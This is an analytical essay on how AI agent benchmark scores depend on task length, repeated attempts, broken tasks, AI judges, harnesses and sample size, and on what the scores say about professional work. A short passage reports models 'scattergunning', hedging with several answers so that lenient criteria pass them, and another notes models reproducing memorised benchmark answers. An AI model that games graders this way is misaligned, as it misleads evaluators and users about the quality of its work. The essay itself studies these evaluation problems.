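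Zhao uses repeated runs to avoid the problem. If the hazard is constant, passing an 8-hour task twice is as likely as passing a similar 16-hour task once, since both require 16 hours without a fatal error. This remains true if some tasks are harder than others, provided the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. If the hazard fell during a task, a fatal error would be less likely in the second half of the 16-hour task than in a second run of the 8-hour task, so passing the 16-hour task once would be more likely than passing the 8-hour task twice.

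In METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the typical frontier model, two passes on a task were about as likely as one pass on a task only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long, which suggests that the hazard rises, if anything. This could equally mean that errors build up during a task or that difficulty grows faster than human working time. Zhao's result depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm, and for the newer set of tasks it disappears when only tasks with real human timings are included. Settling the question would require versions of the same task at several lengths.

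The formula 2^(−*t*/*T*) is still a useful rough estimate of the success rate for tasks near an agent's 50% horizon. Like the alternatives, it's a poor guide to very high reliability. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, although the two fit the data about equally well.

### One attempt or eight

An agent can get different results on the same task from one run to the next, so benchmarks sometimes run each task several times. Two statistics describe the results of *k* attempts:

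- pass@*k* is the share of tasks on which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.
- pass^*k* is the share of tasks on which all *k* attempts succeed.

If an agent's chance of passing a particular task is *p*, and its attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and its chance of succeeding every time is *p*^*k*. The benchmark-wide figures are the averages of these chances across tasks. They can't be calculated from the average success rate alone, as the next table shows for three imaginary agents with the same score on one attempt.

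| Agent | One attempt | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes half of the tasks and never passes the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Passes every task half of the time | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Always passes a third, never passes a third, and passes the rest half of the time | 50% | 66.5% | 33.5% |

The agent in the last row resembles GPT-5 in METR's tests. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

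In METR's data, failures mostly recur on the same tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the agent either passed every time or failed every time. That figure would be about 60% if success depended only on the agent, how long the task takes a human, and chance. Because failures recur, requiring repeated success shortens the time horizon less than it otherwise would. Zhao cites an analysis of the same data in which the 50% horizon for succeeding four times out of four is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for succeeding once. With a constant hazard, it would be four times shorter.

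Pass@*k* matters more when the user can easily recognise a success. A programmer with good automatic tests can run an agent eight times and keep the version that passes. A bank that asks for eight loan memos has to pay someone to read them, and that person may not notice which one has the right figure. Pass^*k* is more relevant for a task that comes up every week and has to go right every time.

### What eight attempts show in APEX-Agents

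Vidgen and colleagues ran eight agents eight times on each of the 480 tasks in APEX-Agents, which makes 30,720 runs.

| Model | One attempt | pass@8 | pass^8 | Mean criterion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 36.7% | 13.4% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 40.0% | 11.0% | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% | 34.0% | 8.8% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4% | 37.3% | 6.5% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 31.0% | 7.7% | 32.9% |
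| Grok 4 | 15.2% | 32.9% | 4.7% | 30.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.7% | 11.5% | 1.2% | 14.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.0% | 14.4% | 0.3% | 11.5% |

Gemini 3 Flash had a single-attempt score of 24%. Over eight attempts at each task, it never passed 63% of the tasks, always passed 13%, and had mixed results on the remaining 23%, where it succeeded a little under half of the time. More than half of its single-attempt score therefore came from tasks it passed every time. With a 24% chance on every task, it would have passed 89% of them at least once in eight attempts and almost none all eight times.

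Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro have the same score on one attempt, but Gemini 3 Pro passed more tasks at least once and fewer tasks on every attempt. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better for someone who can easily check results and try again. Someone who gets one attempt and needs to know in advance which tasks will succeed would prefer Claude Opus 4.5. The differences are only two or three percentage points.

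The mean criterion scores happen to be close to the pass@8 figures, but they include partial credit. About a third of Gemini 3 Flash's runs earned some credit without passing, and 40% earned none, partly because 92 of the tasks have only one criterion and so offer no partial credit.

Human working time explains little of the difference between the three professions in this benchmark. Experts estimated that the law tasks take 2.4 hours on average and the banking tasks 1.4 hours, yet Gemini 3 Flash passed nearly the same share of each (26% and 27%). GPT-5 did much worse on law (15%) than on banking (27%), while Gemini 3 Pro did better on law. The time estimates are also rough. Other experts did a fifth of the tasks from scratch and took 1.37 hours on average, compared with an estimate of 1.70 hours for those tasks.

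These results date from January 2026, and newer models have since replaced most of those in the table. Later scores can't simply be added to the table. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) used the same benchmark with each model's default reasoning effort, whereas the public leaderboard uses maximum effort and a later version of the simulated office software, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

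### Where long runs break down

Partial credit can also help show where long runs fail. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 long tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer's terminal. The tasks include reproducing scientific results, repairing software for robots and playing games with many rounds. Runs lasted 89 minutes on average, close to the 90-minute limit, and took about 239 rounds of commands. An agent that was 99% reliable in each round and could not repair its mistakes would get through 239 rounds only 9% of the time.

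Each task has several subtasks, and a program scores each one from 0 to 1. For some subtasks, such as getting a set of software tests to run without errors, the score is either 0 or 1. For others, such as reproducing a measurement, it falls gradually as the agent's result gets further from the correct one. The task's reward is the weighted average of these scores. In many tasks, most of the weight is on hidden checks with harder inputs, so an agent that only makes the visible examples work gets a low reward.

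The best model, Grok 4.5, earned a reward of at least 0.95 on 13 tasks (28.3%) and a perfect reward on nine (19.6%). Averaged over all 17 models, the pass rate falls from 6.4% to 3.2% when passing requires a perfect reward instead of at least 0.95. Ten models had no perfect runs, although every model earned some partial credit.

Out of 782 runs, 50 passed with a reward of at least 0.95, 241 earned almost no reward, and 491 fell in between. Of those 491, 90 were near misses with a reward of at least 0.75. Kimi K2.6 had five near misses and no passes.

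Li and colleagues also found that about 79% of the runs that fell short of 0.95 ran out of time while the agent was still working. These runs were far from finished, with an average reward between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model. In another 19%, the agent stopped on its own before the work was done. On one legal task, seven different models stopped with rewards between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. They apparently treated the work as complete, and checking it again might have raised their rewards enough to pass.

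Li and colleagues conclude that the main problem is finishing long work within the time limit, not getting individual steps right. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the program grades just the final state of a run. A reward of 0.3 could come from an agent making slow, sound progress or from one that spent an hour on a wrong approach. Li and colleagues also adjusted the difficulty of the tasks by testing a model under a 90-minute limit, so the same agents might have quite different pass rates if given three hours.

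### What a reader needs beside the percentage

The mix of task lengths can change a score more than the choice of model does. An agent with a constant hazard and a half-life of 8 hours would score 84% on a benchmark with 90% one-hour tasks and 10% 24-hour tasks, but 20% if the proportions were reversed. An average length doesn't reveal the mix, so readers need success rates by task length. They also need to know whether the lengths came from timing people or from an expert's guess.

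A success rate also depends on how many attempts the model gets and how many must succeed. On APEX-Agents, GPT-5.2 scored 23% with one attempt per task, 40% when at least one of eight attempts had to succeed, and 11% when all eight had to. A single run per task, as in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, gives a fair estimate of the one-attempt rate but doesn't measure the other two.

Finally, a reader needs to know whether an agent keeps failing the same tasks. If it does, trying again won't help much, but a company can use trial runs to find out which kinds of work to give the agent. If the agent fails different tasks from run to run, the company can't sort the work in advance. It would have to check every result, and extra attempts would help only if it could tell good results from bad ones.

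## How much of a score comes from the grading and the test setup?

Alibaba's Qwen 4 Max passes 21.3% of the tasks in Vals AI's version of the Legal Agent Benchmark, but only 9.4% in the version that Artificial Analysis runs. Both firms use a private set of 120 tasks from Harvey, and both pass a deliverable only if it meets every criterion. Since the model and the type of task are the same, the gap must come from the criteria, the judges, the harness or chance.

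### Criteria that no agent could meet

Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria before Vals AI released version 1.1. Those criteria could have made up to 14% of the 120 private tasks impossible to pass. If they were spread at random, they would have affected about 16 tasks, and an agent that passes 27.1% of solvable tasks would have scored about 23.5%, a loss of 3.6 points. Its criterion pass rate would have dropped by only about 0.2 points, because the set has roughly 7,200 criteria.

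Faulty software can also make a task impossible to pass, even for an agent that does the work perfectly. Some legal tasks ask for a redline, which is a contract with the proposed changes marked. Vals AI found that the program that read the submitted Word files dropped tracked changes, so the judges couldn't see what the agent had inserted or deleted. The firm also changed how the harness handles file paths so that deliverables saved to certain folders reach the judges.

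Faults can also raise scores. In July 2026, *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reported that models were hedging, which it calls "scattergunning". The criteria only checked whether a deliverable included the right answer, so an agent unsure whether to use the mean or the median could report both results and pass. Version 1.1 tells agents not to hedge, uses a judge that fails hedged answers, and adds clues to the files so that each task has a single correct answer. Some older models lost more than 20% under the new judge even though they had been told not to hedge, while the newest models generally lost nothing.

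### What audits have found

The most thorough audits cover programming benchmarks, where a program checks the work and grading should be easiest. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks taken from real repairs to open-source software. To weed out faulty tasks, engineers selected them in 2024 from a pool of 1,699, with three experts reviewing each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company nevertheless stopped reporting scores on it.

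OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, but that name isn't in the task description, so a correct repair that uses another name fails.

The audit found 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, not counting any among the 362 tasks it didn't cover. If no model could solve those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, which left little room to measure further improvement.

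Some models had also seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each reproduced details of some original repairs. Models could also see the answers to the public part of the Legal Agent Benchmark, since its tasks and rubrics are freely available online, according to Mercor. The risk is lower for private tasks.

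OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious, and two separate teams then checked the flagged tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of all 731), while software engineers working in groups of five judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

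By then, the top pass rate on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 of those points came from broken tasks. Models can pass broken tasks because some tests check too little and accept incomplete repairs. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Broken tasks can produce undeserved passes as well as undeserved failures, and the overall pass rate doesn't show which is more common.

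Audits of professional benchmarks are rarer and rely more on AI. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent read each task's instructions, files and grading rules, and reported a major fault if it classified the task as unsolvable. It reported major faults in 25.7% of all tasks, including 13.2% of those in mathematics, 38.4% in professional work and 41.5% in medicine.

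The auditing agent also makes mistakes. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, Wang and colleagues compared the agent's findings with 21 faults that the benchmark's maintainers had fixed independently. The agent found 14 of the 21, and 58% of its findings closely matched a fault on the list. On two scientific benchmarks, 50% and 41% of its findings matched. The lists are incomplete, so some unmatched findings were probably real. When reviewers checked 11 findings on tasks outside the maintainers' list, they confirmed eight. The 38.4% for professional work is therefore a rough estimate, and it comes from only eight benchmarks. The survey also left out benchmarks with inherently subjective grading, although many kinds of professional work require such grading.

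After Wang and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and some models changed rank. Part of the rise may have come from removing harder tasks, since complicated tasks are probably both harder to solve and easier to write incorrectly.

Epoch AI now also publishes reviews of benchmarks, an initiative Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in early October. Two weeks later, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported new verdicts in the same publication. The reviewers rated one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", and didn't have enough information to decide on four others.

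### How far to trust the judge

Even a sound rubric gives wrong scores if the judge misapplies it. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that a deliverable meets. If the rubric has 60 criteria and the errors are independent, a perfect deliverable has a 0.99⁶⁰, or 55%, chance of passing all of them. Its criterion pass rate would still average 99%. An agent whose work is flawless on half of the tasks would have a measured all-pass rate of about 27%.

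Judges also pass criteria that they should fail. Let *f* be the share of met criteria that a judge wrongly fails, and *g* the share of unmet criteria that it wrongly passes. A deliverable that misses *m* of *n* criteria then passes with probability

(1 − *f*)^(*n* − *m*) × *g*^*m*

Consider a grader that wrongly fails 1% of the criteria a deliverable meets and wrongly passes 10% of those it misses. If a task has 60 criteria and all must pass, a perfect deliverable passes 55% of the time and a deliverable that misses one criterion passes 5.5% of the time. The two errors would cancel out only if the agent produced about eight deliverables with one miss for every perfect one. They come much closer to canceling out in the criterion pass rate, where an agent that truly meets 96.3% of the criteria would score 95.7%.

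Real judges can be much worse than this. Bennett and colleagues labelled 1,407 criterion verdicts by hand and tested their judges on 354 held-out ones. The false negative rate was 5.3% for the old judge and 8.0% for the new one, which penalises hedging. They accepted the increase because the new judge was much better at catching hedged answers and was more accurate overall than the average of three human graders. With an 8% false negative rate, a perfect deliverable would pass a four-criterion rubric 72% of the time and a 60-criterion rubric less than 1% of the time.

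The legal test's judges credited Gemini 4 Argon with 96.3% of the criteria, so they wrongly failed it on at most 3.7%. But if they wrongly failed it on even 1% of all criteria, about a quarter of its recorded misses would be the judges' mistakes. The two judges at Vals AI must have disagreed at least once, because they gave Argon 65 passing verdicts in total, an odd number.

AI judges are also unreliable substitutes for other measures of quality. *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) graded work on 67 multilingual office tasks in two ways. Scripts checked specific requirements, such as whether values matched, and GPT-5.4 rated each deliverable's quality from 0 to 1. Across 2,010 results, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.23. GPT-5.4 gave the 298 deliverables that met every scripted requirement an average rating of 0.59.

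This doesn't directly measure judge error, because GPT-5.4 was asked for an overall impression and may have noticed real weaknesses that the scripts couldn't detect. But its ratings were oddly extreme, with a third exactly zero. Switching a benchmark from one kind of grading to the other would produce largely unrelated results on the same tasks.

### Why more judges don't solve the problem

Harvey, Vals AI and Artificial Analysis all use judges from several model families. Grupen and colleagues say this prevents grader bias. It does help against a judge that favours models from its own family, but Artificial Analysis found little such favouritism when it checked its three judges.

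Averaging reduces random differences between judges, but it doesn't remove an error they share. If one judge understates a score by two points and another by four, their average is three points too low. Two judges who both mistake a confident tone for a correct analysis will agree and both be wrong. When Artificial Analysis launched its version of the legal test in July 2026, it used a single judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the firm had tested against a panel of leading models. Such a test can't reveal a bias that the whole panel shares, and the firm would need verdicts from lawyers to find one.

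Vals AI and Artificial Analysis calculate the all-pass rate by averaging the judges' verdicts on whole deliverables, so one judge's mistake on a single criterion can lower the score. If three judges each wrongly fail 1% of met criteria, each passes a perfect deliverable 55% of the time, and the average is also 55%. With a majority vote on each criterion, a perfect deliverable would pass 98% of the time if the judges' errors were independent, because two judges would have to make the same mistake to fail it.

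In practice, judges' errors aren't independent. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the AICET group at the National University of Singapore, found that majority voting helped only marginally. AICET got better results by treating an output as suspect if even a few judges flagged it. That makes sense when judges are too lenient, but on a 60-criterion legal rubric it would fail too much good work. If any one of three judges could veto a criterion, and each independently made a wrong veto 1% of the time, a perfect deliverable would pass all 60 criteria only 16% of the time.

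AICET had more success by using human verdicts to estimate how often each judge errs in either direction. With five sets of human-labelled data for calibration, its largest error fell to 1.2%, half that of the best group of 14 models. For a criterion pass rate, the basic correction is

true rate = (observed rate − *g*) / (1 − *f* − *g*)

With the same *f* of 1% and *g* of 10%, an observed rate of 96.3% corresponds to a true rate of 97.0%. The all-pass rate can't be corrected this simply, because it also depends on how the misses are spread across tasks.

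### One model in four harnesses

Li and colleagues also ran the PolyWorkBench tasks in four harnesses with the same files, time limit and grading. The scores below are the average weighted share of scripted requirements met.

| Model | Claude Code | OpenClaw | Hermes | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.3% | 77.8% | 80.5% | 69.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 85.5% | 85.3% | 82.3% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.5% | 79.4% | 83.7% | 80.8% |
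| GLM-5.1 | 78.5% | 78.3% | 79.0% | 78.1% |

Claude Opus 4.8 came first out of eight models in Claude Code, which Anthropic makes, and sixth in Codex, which OpenAI makes. GLM-5.1 scored almost the same in every harness. GPT-5.5 scored higher in Hermes than in Codex, so a model doesn't always do best in its own developer's harness. Each score is the best of up to three runs, which adds some luck, but luck is unlikely to explain Opus 4.8's 22-point range across harnesses.

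Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports smaller but still substantial effects on SWE-bench Verified, where changing the harness moved the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI considers the choice of harness the biggest single influence on overall performance. No choice is neutral, because a shared harness will suit some models better than others, and using a separate one for each model risks tuning the harness to the test.

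### Two versions of one legal test

The two main versions of the legal test use different harnesses, judges and pass rules. The table describes Vals AI's current methods and the methods Artificial Analysis described at launch in July, updated with its later grading changes.

| | Vals AI | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Harvey's, with modifications | Its own, called Stirrup |
| Tools | Six, plus instructions and scripts for Word, Excel and PowerPoint | A simple tool for running code |
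| File names | Harvey's rule, which tolerates small deviations | Must match exactly |
| When the history grows too long | The harness condenses it | The harness condenses it |
| Judges | GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | First Gemini 3.1 Pro, now GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Material hallucination | No separate penalty | Task scores zero since version 1.1 |

Under the exact-name rule, an agent can write a flawless memo and score zero because it saved the file under the wrong name. Some employers might want to know about such carelessness, but that zero doesn't measure legal skill. Vals AI no longer fails runs because their history exceeds the model's limit, and it now reminds a model to continue if it stops without declaring the task finished.

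The next table compares the all-pass rates of nine models that appear on both leaderboards. The last column shows how many material hallucinations Artificial Analysis's judges found.

| Model | Vals AI | Artificial Analysis | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | 23.8% | 10.0% | 0.89 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
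| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.1% | 11.1% | 0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.1% | 8.6% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.3% | 6.9% | 0.09 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

The four OpenAI models' scores hardly change, while the four models above them in the table lose between 44% and 58% of their score. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore rises from fifth place among these nine to first. The hallucination rule is probably the main reason, since OpenAI's models rarely break it, but it can't be the only one. Qwen 4 Max has fewer hallucinations than the other three models that lose heavily, yet its score falls by more than half. Its criterion pass rate also drops, from 95.7% to 91.2%, and the hallucination rule doesn't affect that figure, so the harness or the judges must have contributed. If the exact-name rule still applies, five or six misnamed files would be enough to lower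 the pass rate by that much.

Claude Fable 5.2's low rank at Vals AI, 37th out of 44, is harder to explain. Anthropic's other current models are also in the lower half (Claude Sonnet 5.5 is 28th, Claude Opus 5.5 is 29th and Claude Haiku 5.5 is 40th). Yet Fable 5.2's predecessor, Claude Fable 5, led the first version by Artificial Analysis with 14.2%. Bennett and colleagues also put Claude Fable 5.1 first in APEX-Agents 1.1, which includes corporate law, with 68.6%.

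Refusals are one possible cause, because Anthropic's safeguards can pass a request from Fable to a weaker model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis counted the weaker model's answers as part of Fable 5's score, while Vals AI published one set of scores with those answers and another that treated every refusal as a failure. But most of these cases involved science questions, and on the legal test in July, the safeguards passed on only one of Fable 5's tasks. Unless Fable 5.2 refuses legal tasks far more often, refusals can't explain its low rank.

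Both current leaderboards place Fable 5.2 well behind GPT-6.2 Astra, so Vals AI's setup alone doesn't explain its low score. Fable 5.2's scores on the two leaderboards differ by fewer than three tasks out of 120. Surprisingly, it scores no worse at Artificial Analysis than at Vals AI, even though it hallucinates about as often as Grok 4.7, which loses half of its score at Artificial Analysis. We can't tell why from the published totals.

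Different versions of a test can also give similar scores. In August, Mercor gave Fable 5 a score of 14.4%, almost exactly what Artificial Analysis had found in July. The two scores were further apart for Claude Opus 4.8 (9.4% and 7.5%) and Claude Sonnet 5 (8.6% and 5.0%).

A model's score also depends on its settings. In Artificial Analysis's current version, GPT-6.2 Astra passes 8.1% of tasks at medium reasoning effort and 15.0% at maximum effort. The setting the tester chose for each model can therefore affect how two models compare.

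### The luck of 120 tasks

Even with perfect criteria, judges and software, a different set of 120 legal tasks would give a different score. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error. For a pass rate *p* on *n* tasks, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Argon's score of 27.1% on 120 tasks has a standard error of 4.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 19% to 35%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95 out of 100 tests. The error bars on Vals AI's chart of reasoning efforts extend only one standard error in each direction, so they don't include the true rate about one time in three.

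The two judges grade the same 120 deliverables, so their 240 verdicts don't halve the uncertainty. A second judge gives more information about the grading, but none about how the agent would do on other tasks.

The difference between two scores is even less certain than either score, because luck affects both. If the models' results were independent of each other, chance could easily produce Argon's lead over any of the next ten models at Vals AI, which score between 25.0% and 17.5%. Its lead over GPT-6.2 Astra, in twelfth place with 16.3%, would be the first that is slightly too large for chance to produce easily.

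When two models tend to pass the same tasks, comparing them task by task can be much more informative than comparing their total scores. Suppose Argon passes 32 tasks and Gemini 4 Carbon passes 21. If Argon passes all of Carbon's 21, then 11 tasks are passed only by Argon and none only by Carbon. Two equally good models would produce a result this lopsided about once in a thousand times. If they instead have only six passes in common, Argon alone passes 26 tasks and Carbon alone passes 15, which would happen by chance roughly one time in ten. The difference in total scores is the same in both cases, so readers need the results for each task to tell them apart.

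Scores on smaller groups of tasks are much less reliable. Artificial Analysis has five tasks in each practice area, so a single task can change a model's score in tax or litigation by 20 points. Small differences between settings are equally hard to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 13.3% at high reasoning effort and 12.8% at the next level up, a difference of less than one task.

Testers can reduce sampling error by adding tasks, but halving it takes four times as many. With 2,000 tasks, Argon's standard error would fall to about one point. Even then, a judge who wrongly fails one met criterion in a hundred would fail nearly half of Argon's perfect deliverables.

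## Does a pass rate show what share of professional work AI can do?

In July 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reported that the best AI agent had completed 26.2% of a set of professional assignments from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark that Sun and colleagues run at the University of California, Berkeley. The article presents this result as a test of the prediction that agents will replace people in most knowledge jobs within a year or two.

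The headline would be accurate if the benchmark's tasks were representative of the tasks people do at work, but nobody selected them that way. Like the pass rate Vidgen and colleagues report for APEX-Agents, the 26.2% describes only the benchmark's tasks.

### What Agents' Last Exam contains

The benchmark has 1,490 task instances in 55 subfields, ranging from genomics to fashion. An instance is one runnable case, and several can share a workflow. One machining workflow, for example, has 18 instances, each with a different workpiece. Experts submit past projects that took them days or weeks. Engineers then turn each project into a task on a virtual machine with the relevant software, and other experts check the reference answer. Sun and colleagues report that this last check was still pending for 323 instances.

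The published results cover only the public instances, about 10% of the total. OpenAI's Codex harness with GPT-5.5 completed 26.2% of these, or about 40 out of 150. PYMNTS writes that it completed 26.2% "of all the assignments", which readers would take to mean about 390 out of 1,490.

Each task is scored from 0 to 1, and only a full score counts as a pass. One task requires the agent to simulate how molten plastic fills a mould and report pressures, times and weights to within 1% of hidden reference values. Claude Opus 4.7 set up the simulation properly but estimated some of the values instead of taking them from a finished run, and it scored 0.48. Another task required the model to turn an orchestral recording into a printable score. It exported a file of the notes, but apparently not the printable score or the required screenshot, so it got zero before the grading program compared any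 notes. Both attempts count as failures.

The public tasks come in three tiers. Near-Term has 67 tasks that current agents can partly complete, Full-Spectrum has 55 that cover every subfield, and Last-Exam has the 38 hardest. Some tasks belong to two tiers, so the set has 152 distinct tasks, not 160.

### Results by tier

The table compares the leading agent in a revised version of the paper with two newer models on the archived leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*. Snorkel AI, an AI training data company, helps fund the benchmark and contributes to it.

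| Full pass rate | Near-Term | Full-Spectrum | Last-Exam | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex (revised paper) | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 24.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 52.2% | 30.9% | 10.5% | 34.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 53.7% | 32.7% | 15.8% | 38.2% |

GPT-5.5's overall pass rate is about one in four, whichever version of the benchmark is used. It was 26.2% in the early paper that PYMNTS used, 24.0% in the revised paper, 25.0% on the 9 June leaderboard and 26.6% on the archived leaderboard.

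Results for the hardest tier are much less stable. PYMNTS's July article gave an average of 2.6% across all agents and 8.6% for GPT-5.5 in Codex. The revised paper puts the average below 1% and GPT-5.5 in Codex at zero. In its results table, four of the 15 main combinations of model and harness passed one task each and the rest passed none, for an average of 0.7%. Snorkel AI's *Agents’ Last Exam* (2026), the transcript of a talk by two of the benchmark's creators, had already given the lower figure on 30 June, so the PYMNTS article quoted an outdated number.

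The drop probably happened mainly because the tier now contains different tasks. BestHub's *Why the Human Turing Test Is No Longer Enough*, which summarises an early version of the paper, lists 59 tasks in the easiest tier and 36 in the hardest, compared with 67 and 38 now. Between versions, GPT-5.5's pass rate on the hardest tier fell from 8.6% to zero, while Claude Opus 4.7's average score there rose from 2.1% to 10.0%. Adding weaker models to the average can't explain changes in individual models' results. Most likely, Sun and colleagues moved some tasks that agents had passed into an easier tier, although changes to the grading could have had a similar effect. The hardest tier is meant for tasks that most agents fail, so each such move lowers its average even if the agents stay the same.

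The benchmark has since changed again, to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 public tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra now leads this version with a pass rate of 47.5%. A headline saying that agents fail about half of real job tasks, down from three quarters in July, would overstate their improvement, because part of the difference comes from the new set of tasks. In the same harness, GPT-6 Astra passes 34.2% of the old set and 42.6% of the new one. GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate hardly changed, from 30.6% to 30.3%, so readers can't convert old results into new ones by adding a fixed number of points.

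### One model at 34% and 59%

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a result of 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam in a table that doesn't label the figure. It matches the model's average score on the archived leaderboard, which gives the model a full pass rate of 34.2%. OpenAI's table also uses average scores for the older models, including 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

On the archived leaderboard, the pass rate rose from 26.6% for GPT-5.5 to 34.2% for GPT-6 Astra, and the average score rose from 47.9% to 59.3%. The press quoted a pass rate of 26% in July, and OpenAI published an average score of 59% for Astra. Someone who had seen only these two numbers would conclude that the best result had more than doubled.

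Together, the two numbers also show how close the failed attempts came. If Astra gets full marks on 34.2% of the tasks and averages 59.3% overall, its average on the tasks it fails is

(59.3 − 34.2) / (100 − 34.2) = 38%

By the same calculation, its failed attempts average 63% on the Near-Term tier and 19% on the Last-Exam tier. So many of its failed attempts at the easier tasks are partial successes, while most at the hardest tasks are far from complete.

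The average score doesn't measure the share of work an agent can do either. A score of 0.48 on the mould simulation doesn't mean the agent saved the engineer 48% of the time the task would have taken her. The saving depends on how easily she can repair the result.

Berkeley RDI, which co-leads the benchmark, published both the pass rate and the average score for GPT-5.6 Sol in its *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026). Other publishers give only one of the two, and which one varies. According to LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam*, a page that collects reported results, Google published a pass rate of 39.5% for Gemini 4 Argon in October and an average score of 75.8% for a later model in November. The page ranks both figures in a single list, so the models appear to be 36 points apart. Argon's average score on the v1.1 leaderboard is 69.0%, so the gap in average score is closer to seven points, and some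 of that may come from the different harnesses.

### Which work gets into a benchmark

Sun and colleagues first selected occupations, using a language model to screen the US government's occupational database for work that people do mainly on a computer. This left 117 of the 867 detailed occupations in the official classification. They grouped these into 51 subfields and added four for newer kinds of work. The 55 "industries" in the press report therefore leave out most occupations, including nearly all physical work.

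Within those subfields, a task must match real practice, take an expert substantial time and have a result that a program can check objectively. Sun and colleagues would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because a grader would have nothing to compare the result with. They would accept a task to rebuild an existing game in a particular program, since a script can compare the maps, characters and events with the original. In their talk, they recommend this kind of redesign for work that seems hard to check.

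But the redesigned task is a different job. Someone who rebuilds a game must be as skilled with the software as the game's original designer, but doesn't have to decide what would be fun to play. A legal task might similarly change from "advise this client whether to settle" to "calculate the fees owed under this agreement", and the benchmark does include a task on calculating legal fees.

The benchmark can still include some work that has several valid results. For numerical tasks, experts can set a range of acceptable answers. For machining, the grader checks that the tool never collides with anything and that the finished part has the right shape, whichever path the tool takes. But Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), an introduction to the benchmark for potential contributors, rules out "open-ended work with infinite valid outputs". It also warns that the benchmark is not a direct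 forecast of the labour market.

These rules probably push the pass rate in opposite directions. The rule about objective checks may favour agents, because they can aim at a clear target more easily than at a vague one. But requiring tasks that take experts days excludes the short routine jobs that agents do best, such as updating a record or summarising a meeting. The team also runs leading agents on new tasks to calibrate the difficulty before release. We don't know which effect is larger, so we can't say whether agents would do better or worse on professional work as a whole.

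SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, released the GDPx benchmark on 1 November 2026, with 206 tasks from 14 specialised data suppliers. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise Agents' Last Exam and GDPval for choosing fields from official lists of occupations or by their share of the economy. They argue that much of the economy's work doesn't justify the price of the strongest models, so a benchmark should concentrate on the fields where those models are most valuable. GDPx covers 11 such fields, including chip design, biology, law, quantitative trading and AI research itself, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate.

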